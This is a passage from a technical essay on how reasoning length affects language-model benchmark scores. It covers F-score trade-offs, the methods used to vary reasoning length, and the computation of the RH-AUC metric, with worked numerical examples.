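An incorrect answer adds 2 to the denominator and an abstention adds 1. The F-score therefore does penalise a wrong answer more than an abstention, but the difference is small enough for a few extra correct answers to make up for many extra errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, the second time with longer reasoning:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | F-score |
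|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 40 | 20 | 40 | 80 / 160 = 50% |
| Longer reasoning | 45 | 35 | 20 | 90 / 180 = 50% |

With longer reasoning, the model attempts 20 more questions and gets 5 right and 15 wrong. Its F-score stays the same, even though its hallucination rate rises from 20% to 35% and its error rate among attempted answers rises from 33% to 44%.

Each extra attempt adds 1 to the F-score's denominator, and each extra correct answer adds 2 to its numerator, so the F-score stays the same whenever the share of extra answers that are right is half the F-score. In this example, that share is 25%. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a corresponding result for programs that sort items into two classes: if the program's probabilities are accurate, it gets the highest F-score by accepting every item whose probability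 is above half of that score. A language model trying to maximise its F-score on SimpleQA should likewise answer many questions that it will probably get wrong. This loophole is wider than the one Wei and colleagues warned of, which covered guesses that are at least 50% likely to be right.

GPT-5 comes very close to this break-even point. Zhao and colleagues found that as its reasoning tokens grew tenfold on SimpleQA, its hallucination rate rose by 9 points while its F-score stayed near 52%. Its wrong answers therefore increased by about 60%, from 14.9% of questions at low effort to about 24%. Because the F-score hardly changed, its right answers can have risen by only two or three points from 41.4%.

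The rise in errors disappears only because the F-score combines errors and correct answers into one number. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 at three effort settings, so measuring at too few lengths isn't the cause.

The F-score can also hide differences between two models at a single setting. In the original SimpleQA results, Claude 3 Haiku had an F-score of 8.2% and GPT-4o mini had 8.6%. Both are old, weak models that answered few questions correctly. But Claude 3 Haiku abstained on three-quarters of the questions and was wrong on 19.6%, while GPT-4o mini abstained on fewer than 1% and was wrong on 90.5%.

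The F-score is still a valid measure, but it sets a trade-off between right and wrong answers. At a score of 50%, one extra right answer offsets three extra wrong ones, which may be fine for a pub quiz but would be terrible for questions about drug doses. Wei and colleagues suggest making the trade-off explicit: a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. The net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses *p* = 1, so one wrong answer cancels one right one. By that rule, the invented model above falls from 20 to 10, and GPT-5 loses 6 or 7 points between low and high effort.

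Even so, a model that added 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones would keep the same net score, and no value of *p* suits everyone. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy, hallucination rate and abstention rate together, so readers can decide for themselves how many right answers make up for a wrong one.

### The argument against measuring at one length

Liu and colleagues object to fixed-length scores as well as to averages. Spelled out, their argument is:

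1. Reasoning and perception peak at different lengths.
2. Models and settings differ in how long they reason.
3. A comparison at one point therefore partly reflects the length at which someone happened to make it.

The evidence that the two abilities peak at different lengths is decent but less conclusive than it looks. Liu and colleagues plotted the reasoning tests, where the later peaks appeared, over 0 to 600 tokens but the perception tests over only 0 to 300, so a perception peak at 400 tokens could not have appeared. The early perception peaks are probably real, since the scores generally rose and then fell within that range, but the graphs don't show how the two abilities compare at 500 tokens.

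The different peaks also matter less if a model can adjust its length to the question. All nine reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested on RH-Bench, their set of 1,000 image questions, already do this to some extent. They wrote 2.5 to 3.9 times as many tokens on the reasoning questions as on the perception questions. OpenVLThinker-7B, for example, averaged 460 tokens on reasoning and 188 on perception. A model that reasons briefly about photographs and at length about geometry could in principle be near its peak on both. The trade-off in Model 1 applies when the model has to use the same length for every question.

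Some scores barely depend on length. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting and at high effort as a grader of 200 proofs. Gemini used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at the default and 10,400 at high effort, and it agreed with the reference grades 84% of the time at both settings. The equal scores hide ten decisions that changed but cancelled out. On a different sample of proofs, the open model GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest. A fixed-length score would therefore be a fair summary of Gemini's performance on this task, but not of GPT-OSS-120B's.

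Models differ in how many tokens they generate. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six recent models with no tight limit on their reasoning, and their average lengths ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. The ratio between models can be much larger on easy questions. In the basic arithmetic tests of Srivastava and colleagues, Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens and the related Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 6,781, and the shorter answers were right more often.

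Using the same effort setting for every model doesn't equalise their generation lengths either. *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, found that models set to "medium" averaged from 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, only 7% to 20% of their budget.

### Whether rankings really change

Even if both premises hold, a comparison at one length may still put models in the right order. If one model is 30 points better than another and neither model's score changes by more than 5 points as the length changes, any length will give the same ranking. The ranking becomes unreliable when the gap between models is small compared with the effect of length.

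In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested whether the ranking of four open models changes with the limit on response length. They used three sets of mathematics and science questions and seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On all three sets, the highest-scoring model depended on the limit. On school mathematics problems, LLaMA-3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% with a 256-token limit. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B scored about 95%, while LLaMA-3.3 70B had levelled off at about 78%.

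These reversals hold for anyone who has to work within such a limit, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning, because the researchers marked a response wrong if it hit the limit before reaching an answer. At short limits, the test partly measures which model reaches an answer in the fewest tokens. On the hardest science questions, the smallest model led at 512 tokens because it was cut off less often. It scored 21.2%, while guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%.

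Guedes de Souza and Panisson tried to correct for this by comparing the models only on questions that all four had finished. GPT-OSS 20B still led on two sets at the 4,096 limit. This confirms which model was ahead when the models had plenty of room to answer, but it doesn't show that anything other than unfinished answers caused the lead to change.

The researchers also counted 1,193 cases in which a model finished its response under two limits and was right under the lower one but wrong under the higher. They attribute these cases to overthinking, but a simpler explanation may well be variation between runs, or between the several companies that hosted some of the models. The prompts didn't mention the limit, and the researchers had set the models to choose the most probable token at every step, so a response that finished within 256 tokens should come out the same when the limit is 4,096.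 The study also doesn't include dedicated reasoning models such as o1.

On an early 2026 leaderboard for the factual test by Jackson and colleagues, two models swap places between effort settings, with no such limit to explain it. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than its successor GPT-5.2 at medium effort (38.9% to 37.7%), but GPT-5.2 was ahead at each model's highest listed setting (43.8% to 40.7%). The gap at medium effort is about 70 questions out of 6,000 and could be partly chance. The conclusion of Liu and colleagues is therefore a sound warning, especially for models with similar scores, but these comparisons don't show that fixed-length rankings are usually wrong.

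### The default setting

One could object that most people never change the effort setting, so only the score at the default setting matters in practice.

A single score is enough for some users. The length or setting at which someone actually uses a model is its *operating point*. If a company will run a model at one setting, on questions like those in the test, it needs the score at that setting. For example, a buyer who will only use medium length has no reason to prefer Model 4 to Model 1. Some models don't let users choose a length. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts no manual reasoning budget and adjusts its own length, according to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*. Its ordinary score therefore already reflects the length that users will get.

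But published scores often aren't measured at the default effort setting. Epoch AI, a research group that compares models, lists GPT-5 at high effort and Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort. Someone who picks a model from such a list and runs it at a lower setting is relying on a score measured at a different one. Leaderboards can avoid this by listing each setting separately, as Artificial Analysis does.

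The default score is also little help to anyone who can change the setting. If Model 1 misreads too many photographs at medium length, the user should shorten its reasoning. If Model 4 has the same problem, the user should lengthen its reasoning, even though the two models have the same scores at medium. Users can measure part of the curve themselves by following the recommendation in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which is to start at medium or high effort on a sample of their own questions and go higher only if the gain in accuracy justifies the extra tokens and delay.

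Length varies even at the default setting. The nine models on RH-Bench wrote several times as much on one kind of question as on another. If a company's questions are harder than those in the test, its model will probably reason for longer than it did in the test, and the published score will reflect a length that the company seldom sees.

The objection is a reason to measure at one length, but not to merge scores. Two models that score (60, 50) and (50, 60) at their default lengths have the same average, but someone who mainly wants photographs described accurately should choose the second.

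## How is reasoning length varied in an experiment?

A trade-off curve needs scores from the same model at several reasoning lengths. To vary the length, researchers can stop the model early, make it continue, use a setting its developer provides, or alter its internal states. Each method also changes the answers for reasons other than length, and these changes can be mistaken for effects of length.

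### Hard token limits

The simplest method is to set a maximum number of tokens. If the software just stops the output at the limit, a model that is still reasoning never gives an answer. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, avoided this with a method they call *budget forcing*. A reasoning model normally ends its trace with a special marker and then writes its answer. When a trace reached the limit, their software inserted the marker, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model had to answer with whatever it had worked out so far.

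A plain cut-off can produce a steep trend by itself. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 school mathematics problems with its reasoning mode off and changed only the limit:

| Token limit | Responses that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

The model wrote much the same solutions each time, and the limit only determined how many of them it finished. Plotting these scores against length would therefore wrongly suggest that the model improves enormously as it writes more. With the reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all 256 on its trace and wrote no answer. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the grading program sometimes found the right number in the unfinished trace. Verma recommends raising the limit until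 almost no responses hit it, and reporting the share that did.

Even when a model has to answer at the limit, accuracy that rises with the limit mostly shows how long the model's solutions are. It can't show that extra reasoning takes the model beyond what it would achieve if left alone. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tightened the limit on four models as they solved competition mathematics problems. Each reduction made the models fail more problems, because the solutions to those problems no longer fit. Models that normally write short solutions began to lose correct answers when the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed. The model from *s1*, whose long traces contain a lot of repetition, could still be right with a third of its usual output.

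A limit can distort the hallucination rate in either direction, depending on what the model does when it reaches the limit. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, Google's thinking budget worked like a hard limit, so Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained more, and therefore hallucinated less, on a small budget. On a question about the size of a bail bond in 2006, the model used up a budget of 256 tokens while still planning how to find the figure. With 512 tokens, it answered $2 million instead of the correct $3,000.

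Gemini 2.5 Pro more often answered anyway, so on FRAMES a tight budget made Flash hallucinate less and Pro hallucinate more. One FRAMES question asked who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Pro got as far as the new birth year, 1958, and then named Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it correctly named Harold Wilson.

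Token limits can also affect results for long responses. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of three small models to write at different lengths. Accuracy often rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The test allowed 32,000 tokens per response, so the versions that wrote the most might have failed only because they reached the limit. The researchers retested one of the three models with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and the fall persisted.

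The share of responses that hit the limit hardly changed either, so most of those that exceeded 32,000 tokens also exceeded 64,000. This rules out the explanation that the limit was only slightly too low. Unfinished responses could still account for part of the fall, since a response that never ends counts as wrong under any limit, but that would be a failure of the model rather than a flaw in the test.

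### Appending "Wait"

Budget forcing can also lengthen a trace. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", and the model continues. In an example from Muennighoff and colleagues, a model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to answer. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

Adding the word "Wait" can affect the answer, because it hints that something is wrong. On 198 hard science questions, the same model scored 57.6% when it stopped naturally. It scored 55.1% when the researchers deleted the marker that ends the reasoning twice and added nothing, and 59.6% when they added "Wait" after each deletion. The gap between the two kinds of extension is only nine questions, so some of it may be chance, but it is larger than the gap between either one and stopping naturally.

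Extra tokens also don't guarantee extra reasoning. Wu asked a model whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. It chose 9.11, corrected itself after one "Wait", and went back to 9.11 after another. More often, the response didn't change. After a second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7% of the time, which increased T by the length of a whole solution without adding any reasoning.

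Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used "Wait" to extend traces much further. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. To get traces shorter than the natural length, they had to use a token limit instead. Their curves therefore switch methods at the natural length, and some of any rise in accuracy below that length may come from lifting the limit.

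In another version of the experiment, the researchers gave every trace an exact token count, from 256 to 16,384, before letting the model answer. They kept adding "Wait" to traces that were too short and cut off those that were too long. This gives complete control over the reasoning length T, but it leaves long solutions unfinished at the low counts and pads short ones at the high counts, so a problem that the model could solve in 200 tokens still gets 16,384 at the highest setting.

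Liu and colleagues limited their models' reasoning to 4,096 tokens and then used "Wait" to prompt them to continue. Reasoning traces on RH-Bench averaged under 500 tokens, so on similar questions the models would nearly always have finished reasoning before they were given "Wait".

### Stopping at a sentence boundary

A token limit can cut a trace in the middle of a sentence or a calculation. Tian and colleagues avoided this by cutting at punctuation. Their method leaves the text before the cut untouched, so it disturbs the reasoning less than adding "Wait" does, but it can only shorten a trace.

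A low score after an early cut also shows only what the model had worked out by that point, which may be less than it could have worked out in the same number of tokens. A model that normally writes 300 tokens may spend the first 100 restating the question and making a plan. If it had been trained to finish within 100 tokens, it might have started examining the picture immediately.

*From Perception to Integration* (2026) trained a detector to decide when a model had reasoned enough. The software then closed the trace and appended "Therefore, the answer is". This can save tokens, but it doesn't produce a point on a curve at a chosen length, because the detector sets the length separately for each question. The paper counts T as all tokens before the trace closes, or all tokens in the response if the trace never closes, so a model stuck in a loop has a very long reasoning length.

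### Effort settings and retraining

Outsiders studying closed commercial models usually have to vary reasoning length through the effort setting or thinking budget. Customers use these controls too, so a curve drawn across them describes choices that people can actually make. But developers don't publish everything they train a model to do differently at each setting. High effort may also make a model more willing to answer or more thorough in checking, and a researcher who sees only the answers can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of added length.

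Some experiments change the instructions along with the reasoning setting. Zhao and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4's thinking budget from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, but they also stated the budget in the prompt and instructed the model to use all of it. Any effect could come from the wording, the budget or both.

Telling a model in the prompt how long to reason works poorly by itself. The model from *s1* stayed within a stated token limit in only two of five test runs, because it couldn't count its tokens reliably. When Muennighoff and colleagues limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before.

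Some models let users switch reasoning off entirely. Turning reasoning on is a different intervention from extending it, so a smooth curve that uses the off setting as its zero point could be misleading. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. When the models were wrong, reasoning made them more likely to give the same wrong answer on repeated attempts. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 38% to 51%. By contrast, Ghosal and colleagues found that forcing a model past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied.

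Researchers can also train a separate version of the model for each length, as Nohara and colleagues did. Each version then writes at its length without interruption, but every point on the curve comes from a different model. Training for length also has side effects. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for writing more, and later in training the added length tended to come with more repetition. When they rewarded Qwen3-4B for writing less, its responses got shorter at first and then longer again, mostly because its wrong answers got longer.

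### Steering the internal states

Liu and colleagues used a third method, called *latent state steering*, for their main graphs. At each processing layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*. Steering changes these numbers while the model is writing. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the model's responses to the questions in a benchmark and sort the traces into a long group and a short group by token count.
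2. Feed each question and its trace back into the model and record the hidden states at every layer.
3. At each layer, average the states over the tokens of each trace, and then over all the traces in each group.
4. Subtract the short average from the long average. The result, *d*, is the direction at that layer that separates long traces from short ones.
5. When the model writes a new response, add a multiple of *d* at every layer:

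steered state = original state + *α* × *d*

The multiplier *α* runs from −0.15 to 0.15. Positive values make the trace longer and negative values make it shorter.

Suppose a hidden state contained only two numbers instead of thousands. If the long traces average (0.8, 0.2) at some layer and the short ones average (0.4, 0.6), then *d* is (0.4, −0.4). With *α* at 0.15, the software adds 0.06 to the first number and subtracts 0.06 from the second. With *α* at −0.15, it does the reverse.

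Steering doesn't cut off the reasoning or insert words, but *d* contains every average difference between the long and short traces, not just length. If the long traces come mostly from hard questions, *d* also points from easy questions towards hard ones, and a positive *α* may make the model treat a simple photograph like a difficult problem.

This is more serious because Liu and colleagues took the traces from the test benchmark. They sorted the traces by length, not correctness, so they didn't give the model the answers. But wrong answers are often longer than right ones. If that was true here, *d* points partly from right answers towards wrong ones on the test questions, and this would affect the scores at different values of *α*. Steering might also work less well on new questions. The researchers could have avoided both problems by computing *d* from a separate set of questions, with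 a long and a short trace for each.

Pushing a model's hidden states away from their normal values could also do some damage, whatever the direction. Scores would then be highest near *α* = 0 and fall on both sides, like the rise and fall Liu and colleagues found. The peak for reasoning would also come at a higher token count than the peak for perception, because the models naturally write more on reasoning questions. But Liu and colleagues report a similar rise and fall with token limits and "Wait", so damage is probably not the whole explanation. A push of the same size in a random direction would show how much the damage contributes.

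### Sorting answers by natural length

A researcher could avoid all these interventions by letting the model answer normally and comparing its long responses with its short ones. But harder questions tend to produce longer traces, so this comparison would confound length with difficulty.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, and the length of the trace makes no difference to either figure. It writes short traces for 80 of the easy questions and 20 of the hard ones:

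| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short traces | 72 right out of 80 | 6 right out of 20 | 78% |
| Long traces | 18 right out of 20 | 24 right out of 80 | 42% |

Long traces appear 36 points less accurate even though length has no effect on accuracy. Even if a longer trace raised accuracy by 10 points on both kinds of question, the long group would score only 52%, still far below the short group.

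Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, removed this problem by sampling ten responses to each question and ranking each question's responses by length. The shortest response to every question goes into one group, the second shortest into another, and so on, so all ten groups contain the same questions. Accuracy usually peaked between the second and fourth shortest responses and then declined. In one of the four combinations of model and question set, the shortest responses were the most accurate.

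The gap was far larger when they compared across questions. On one set of mathematics problems, a model's correct responses averaged 2,460 tokens and its incorrect ones 6,106. The limit was about 8,000 tokens, so many of the long incorrect responses were probably cut off, which would mean the gap reflects truncation as well as difficulty.

A model that starts badly may backtrack and try again, which makes its response longer, so comparing responses to the same question still doesn't show that length causes errors. Muennighoff and colleagues resampled responses until each fell under a given length, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. With budget forcing, the same model had done better on the same 30 problems as its traces got longer. They suspected that the longer resampled responses were more often ones that had started badly. In one case, the short response had gone straight to the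 right approach, while the longer one had backtracked repeatedly.

The mix of questions also matters. He et al. compared the length of each response with the average length of correct responses to the same question. Length made little difference on questions the model nearly always or almost never got right, and mattered mainly on those it got right between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. Two benchmarks could therefore give the same model differently shaped curves just because one has more questions of medium difficulty.

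### What counts as the same length?

Each point on a trade-off curve pairs a reasoning score with a perception score "at the same length". Liu and colleagues graph reasoning scores up to 600 tokens but perception scores only up to 300, so their graphs have no perception score to pair with a reasoning score at 450 tokens.

"The same length" could mean the same number of tokens, or it could mean the same setting, such as one value of *α* or one effort level, whatever number of tokens that produces. The choice can determine whether a trade-off appears at all. Here is an invented model at four settings:

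| Setting | Reasoning tokens and score | Perception tokens and score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 tokens, 40% | 75 tokens, 60% |
| 2 | 300 tokens, 50% | 150 tokens, 70% |
| 3 | 450 tokens, 60% | 225 tokens, 66% |
| 4 | 600 tokens, 58% | 300 tokens, 58% |

If we match by token count, only 150 and 300 tokens appear in both columns. The (reasoning, perception) pairs are (40, 70) and (50, 58), so reasoning improves by 10 points while perception drops by 12. If we match by setting, the pairs are (40, 60), (50, 70), (60, 66) and (58, 58). Both abilities improve from the first setting to the second, trade off only from the second to the third, and get worse from the third to the fourth.

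Matching by setting is more useful to someone choosing an effort level, because the model will write different amounts for different questions at that level. Matching by token count is better for testing whether 300 tokens harm perception more than 150. The definition of RH-AUC describes T as a length that controls how far the trace extends, which could mean either the setting or the token count.

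With steering, even an identical setting may be a different intervention on each benchmark. If Liu and colleagues computed *d* separately for each benchmark, as their description seems to imply, then *α* = 0.1 steers the model in different directions on the reasoning and perception questions. Reporting both average token counts beside each pair of scores, along with the method used to obtain them, would at least show readers which lengths the curve compares.

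## How is RH-AUC computed?

Testing a model at several generation lengths gives a reasoning score and a perception score at each length. RH-AUC is the area under a curve drawn through these pairs of scores. The scores come from RH-Bench, a set of image questions that Liu and colleagues put together for this purpose.

### The questions in RH-Bench

Of the 1,000 questions, 500 test reasoning and 500 test perception. The reasoning questions come from MathVision and MathVista, which contain mathematics problems with pictures; MMMU, which covers many academic subjects; and ScienceQA. The perception questions come from MMHal-Bench, MMVP, HallusionBench and VMCBench. Both halves mix multiple-choice and open questions. The researchers inspected the reference answers and the grades by hand.

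GPT-4o grades open perception questions on a scale from 0 to 6, and scores below 3 count as hallucinations. The scale appears to come from MMHal-Bench, which *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) introduced with GPT-4 as the grader. According to *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), responses rated 3 to 6 contain no hallucination and range from uninformative (3) to very informative with good analysis (6). Responses rated 0 to 2 contain a hallucination and also range from uninformative to very informative. The cut-off at 3 therefore separates responses with a hallucination from those without one.

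If GPT-4o applies the same ratings on RH-Bench, an uninformative response can count as correct. For example, a model asked what the people in a photograph are doing might reply that they seem to be busy with something. That reply is vague but not false, so it would get a 3 and pass. A model that became vaguer as its traces got longer could therefore keep a good perception score on these questions.

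The vague answers can affect only part of the score. Liu and colleagues list MMVP and VMCBench as multiple-choice sets, so the 0 to 6 scale presumably applies to questions from MMHal-Bench and HallusionBench. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) reports that MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, spread evenly over eight types such as counting, spatial relations and objects that aren't there. MMHal-Bench can therefore supply at most a fifth of the perception half.

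A bigger worry is that some perception questions may actually test reasoning. *Reasoning Matters* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses VMCBench as a general test of perception and reasoning. VMCBench includes mathematics problems and questions from MMMU, which is also a source for the reasoning half. Unless Liu and colleagues left such questions out, a model can read a diagram correctly and still lose perception points by getting the algebra wrong. The two scores would then tend to rise and fall together, and the curve would understate any trade-off between them.

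### From scores to an area

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose *n* reasoning lengths. At each length T, measure the reasoning score R_T and the perception score H_T.
2. Apply min-max normalisation to the reasoning scores, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Do the same to the perception scores.
3. Sort the pairs from the lowest reasoning score to the highest.
4. Plot the pairs with reasoning on the horizontal axis and perception on the vertical axis, join neighbouring points with straight lines, and add up the area under the lines.

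The formula for step 2, with the same form for H, is

rescaled R = (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)

In step 4, the area under each line is a trapezoid. Its width is the gap between two neighbouring reasoning scores, and its average height is halfway between the two perception scores:

area of one trapezoid = (R_next − R) / 2 × (H_next + H)

RH-AUC is the sum of these *n* − 1 trapezoids.

H is the perception score, not the hallucination rate. Using hallucination rates instead would give higher scores to models that hallucinate more.

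The rescaling in step 2 is there because the raw area depends heavily on how much the reasoning score varies. Suppose a model's reasoning score stays between 58% and 60% at every length and its perception score is always 90%. The curve is only 0.02 wide, so its raw area is 0.018, which would be a terrible result for an excellent and very stable model. Rescaling the reasoning scores stretches the curve to a width of 1. (It creates a different problem for this model, because a perception score that never changes has no range to rescale and the formula divides by zero.)

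Step 3 also leaves the order undefined when two lengths give the same reasoning score. For example, suppose an invented model scores (40, 70), (45, 66), (45, 54) and (60, 50), with reasoning first in each pair. Its area is 0.30 if the 66 comes before the 54, and 0.45 if the 54 comes first. Exact ties will be uncommon but are possible, because a score on 500 questions moves in steps of 0.2 points.

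### A worked example

Models 2 and 3 are invented. The table gives their scores in percent, again with reasoning first, and then the same scores after rescaling within each model:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | (40, 70) | (50, 68) | (60, 50) |
| Model 2, rescaled | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.9) | (1, 0) |
| Model 3 | (40, 70) | (50, 52) | (60, 50) |
| Model 3, rescaled | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.1) | (1, 0) |

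For example, Model 2's perception scores run from 50 to 70, so its 68 becomes (68 − 50) / 20 = 0.9. The pairs are already in order of reasoning score, which leaves two trapezoids for each model:

Model 2: 0.5/2 × (1 + 0.9) + 0.5/2 × (0.9 + 0) = 0.475 + 0.225 = 0.70

Model 3: 0.5/2 × (1 + 0.1) + 0.5/2 × (0.1 + 0) = 0.275 + 0.025 = 0.30

Models 2 and 3 have identical scores at the short length and at the long length, and their reasoning and perception scores average 55 at both. They differ in how soon they lose perception as their reasoning improves. Model 2 loses only 2 points of perception over its first 10-point gain in reasoning, then 18 over the next 10. Model 3 loses the 18 points first, then the 2. Someone who wants decent reasoning and accurate descriptions would much prefer Model 2, which has the larger area under its curve.

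Using hallucination rates by mistake would reverse the ranking of these two models. Model 2's rates would be 30%, 32% and 50%, and its area would be 0.30, while Model 3's area would be 0.70.

When the rescaling is done within each model, the horizontal axis is 1 unit long, so the area equals the average height of the curve. Model 2's area of 0.70 means that its perception score, averaged over reasoning scores between 40% and 60%, is 70% of the way from its worst to its best. In the original units, this average is 64% (50 + 0.70 × 20). For Model 3, it is 56%.

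It doesn't take an area to tell these models apart, though. Averaging the two scores at medium length gives 59 for Model 2 and 51 for Model 3. In fact, the medium length supplies all the information in this example. After rescaling, both curves start at (0, 1) and end at (1, 0), and for any such curve with one point (*a*, *b*) in between, the sum of the trapezoids simplifies to

area = (*a* + *b*) / 2

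For Model 2, that is (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70. So with three lengths and a steady trade-off, RH-AUC is the average of the two rescaled scores at the middle length. This is a little awkward, because Liu and colleagues offer RH-AUC as an improvement on simple averages. But they objected to averages taken at a single length, and here the other two lengths set the scale.

With only two lengths, the rescaled curve is a straight line between opposite corners of the square, so the area under it is 0.5 for every model whose scores differ between the two lengths. RH-AUC therefore needs at least three lengths, and in practice more, to capture the curve's shape. The definition does not specify *n*, the number of lengths.

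### Where the reasoning length goes

In their NeurIPS abstract, Liu and colleagues write that RH-AUC quantifies how perception accuracy "changes with reasoning length". But the formula uses length only to match the two scores in each pair. Once the pairs are sorted by reasoning score, length has no further effect on the result.

RH-AUC measures how perception changes with the reasoning score, not with the length of the reasoning. Suppose Model 2 was measured at 100, 200 and 300 tokens. Its area would still be 0.70 if the same scores had come from lengths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, or if the order were reversed, so that the model scored (60, 50) with the shortest traces and (40, 70) with the longest.

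The difference wouldn't matter much if reasoning scores always rose with length, because sorting by one would be the same as sorting by the other. Liu and colleagues found that they generally rise and then fall. The invented model with four settings in the previous section behaves like this if we match its scores by setting. Sorting by reasoning score puts the fourth setting before the third:

| Setting | Scores | Rescaled |
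|---|---|---|
| 1 | (40, 60) | (0, 0.17) |
| 2 | (50, 70) | (0.5, 1) |
| 4 | (58, 58) | (0.9, 0) |
| 3 | (60, 66) | (1, 0.67) |

The area is about 0.53. The curve climbs to the top of the square, drops to the bottom and climbs most of the way back, but the last climb doesn't correspond to anything the model does as its traces get longer. Both scores get worse from the third setting to the fourth. Sorting puts the fourth setting before the third, so the curve runs directly from the second setting to the fourth, then shows an improvement in both scores from the fourth to the third.

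### Comparison with the ROC curve

"AUC" stands for "area under the curve". The best-known example is the area under the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which researchers use to evaluate programs that sort items into two classes. Suppose a program scores every answer by how likely it is to be a hallucination and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more sound answers. The ROC curve plots the share of hallucinations caught against the share of sound answers wrongly flagged, at every threshold.

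Suppose two hallucinated answers get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound answers get 0.6 and 0.2. As the threshold drops, the program flags, in turn, a hallucination, a sound answer, the other hallucination and the other sound answer. The curve rises to 0.5, moves right to 0.5, rises to 1 and moves right to 1, so the area under it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

We can also get this number by counting pairs. There are four ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a sound one, and the hallucinated answer has the higher score in three of them, which gives 0.75. In general, the area under a ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen item of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen item of the other, with ties counting as half.

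*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) uses the area in this way to compare programs that detect false answers about medical images. One of them, SelfCheckGPT-NLI, had an area of 76% on answers from the model LLaVA-Med-7B, but 50%, which is no better than chance, on answers from another model, MedGemma-4B.

RH-AUC lacks this interpretation because there are no two classes of item to draw from, and an area of 0.70 isn't the probability of anything. An area of 0.5 doesn't mean chance performance either. Model 1, which loses one point of perception for each point of reasoning it gains, has scores of 40% to 70%, yet its area is exactly 0.5 when those scores are rescaled within the model.

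The axes of the RH-AUC and ROC curves both run from 0 to 1, but only the ROC axes are fixed. On an ROC curve, a threshold that flags nothing always gives the point (0, 0), and one that flags everything always gives (1, 1), whatever the program. In RH-AUC, 0 and 1 stand for the lowest and highest scores measured, so testing one more length can change which scores they represent.

A ROC curve also never falls, because lowering the threshold can only add flagged answers, so neither share can go down. An RH-AUC curve falls wherever there is a trade-off, because both of its axes measure something good, and it can zigzag, as the four-setting model shows. In this respect it is closer to a *precision–recall* curve, which plots the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations against the share of all hallucinations that the program catches. The endoscopy benchmark also reports the area under the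 precision–recall curve, and notes that this area is more sensitive to how common hallucinations are.

Like the area under a ROC curve, RH-AUC still measures a system's performance over a range of settings instead of at one. The straight line between two points shows the expected scores from choosing randomly between those settings, just as it does for two thresholds on a ROC curve. For example, a user of Model 2 who picked short reasoning for a random half of the questions and medium for the rest would expect scores of (45, 69), halfway between the two measured points.

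RH-AUC also leaves out reasoning length, just as the area under a ROC curve leaves out thresholds and uses only the two shares they produce. Leaving out thresholds loses nothing useful, because a threshold is an arbitrary number on the program's own scale and can be changed freely. Length is a more serious omission because longer reasoning takes more time and money, and length is what the user of a model actually sets.

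### Which scores define 0 and 1?

RH-AUC normalises both scores "to ensure comparability across models", but its definition doesn't specify whether the lowest and highest scores come from each model separately or from all the models together. This matters because rescaling within each model removes any difference in how good the models are overall, while rescaling across models keeps some of it.

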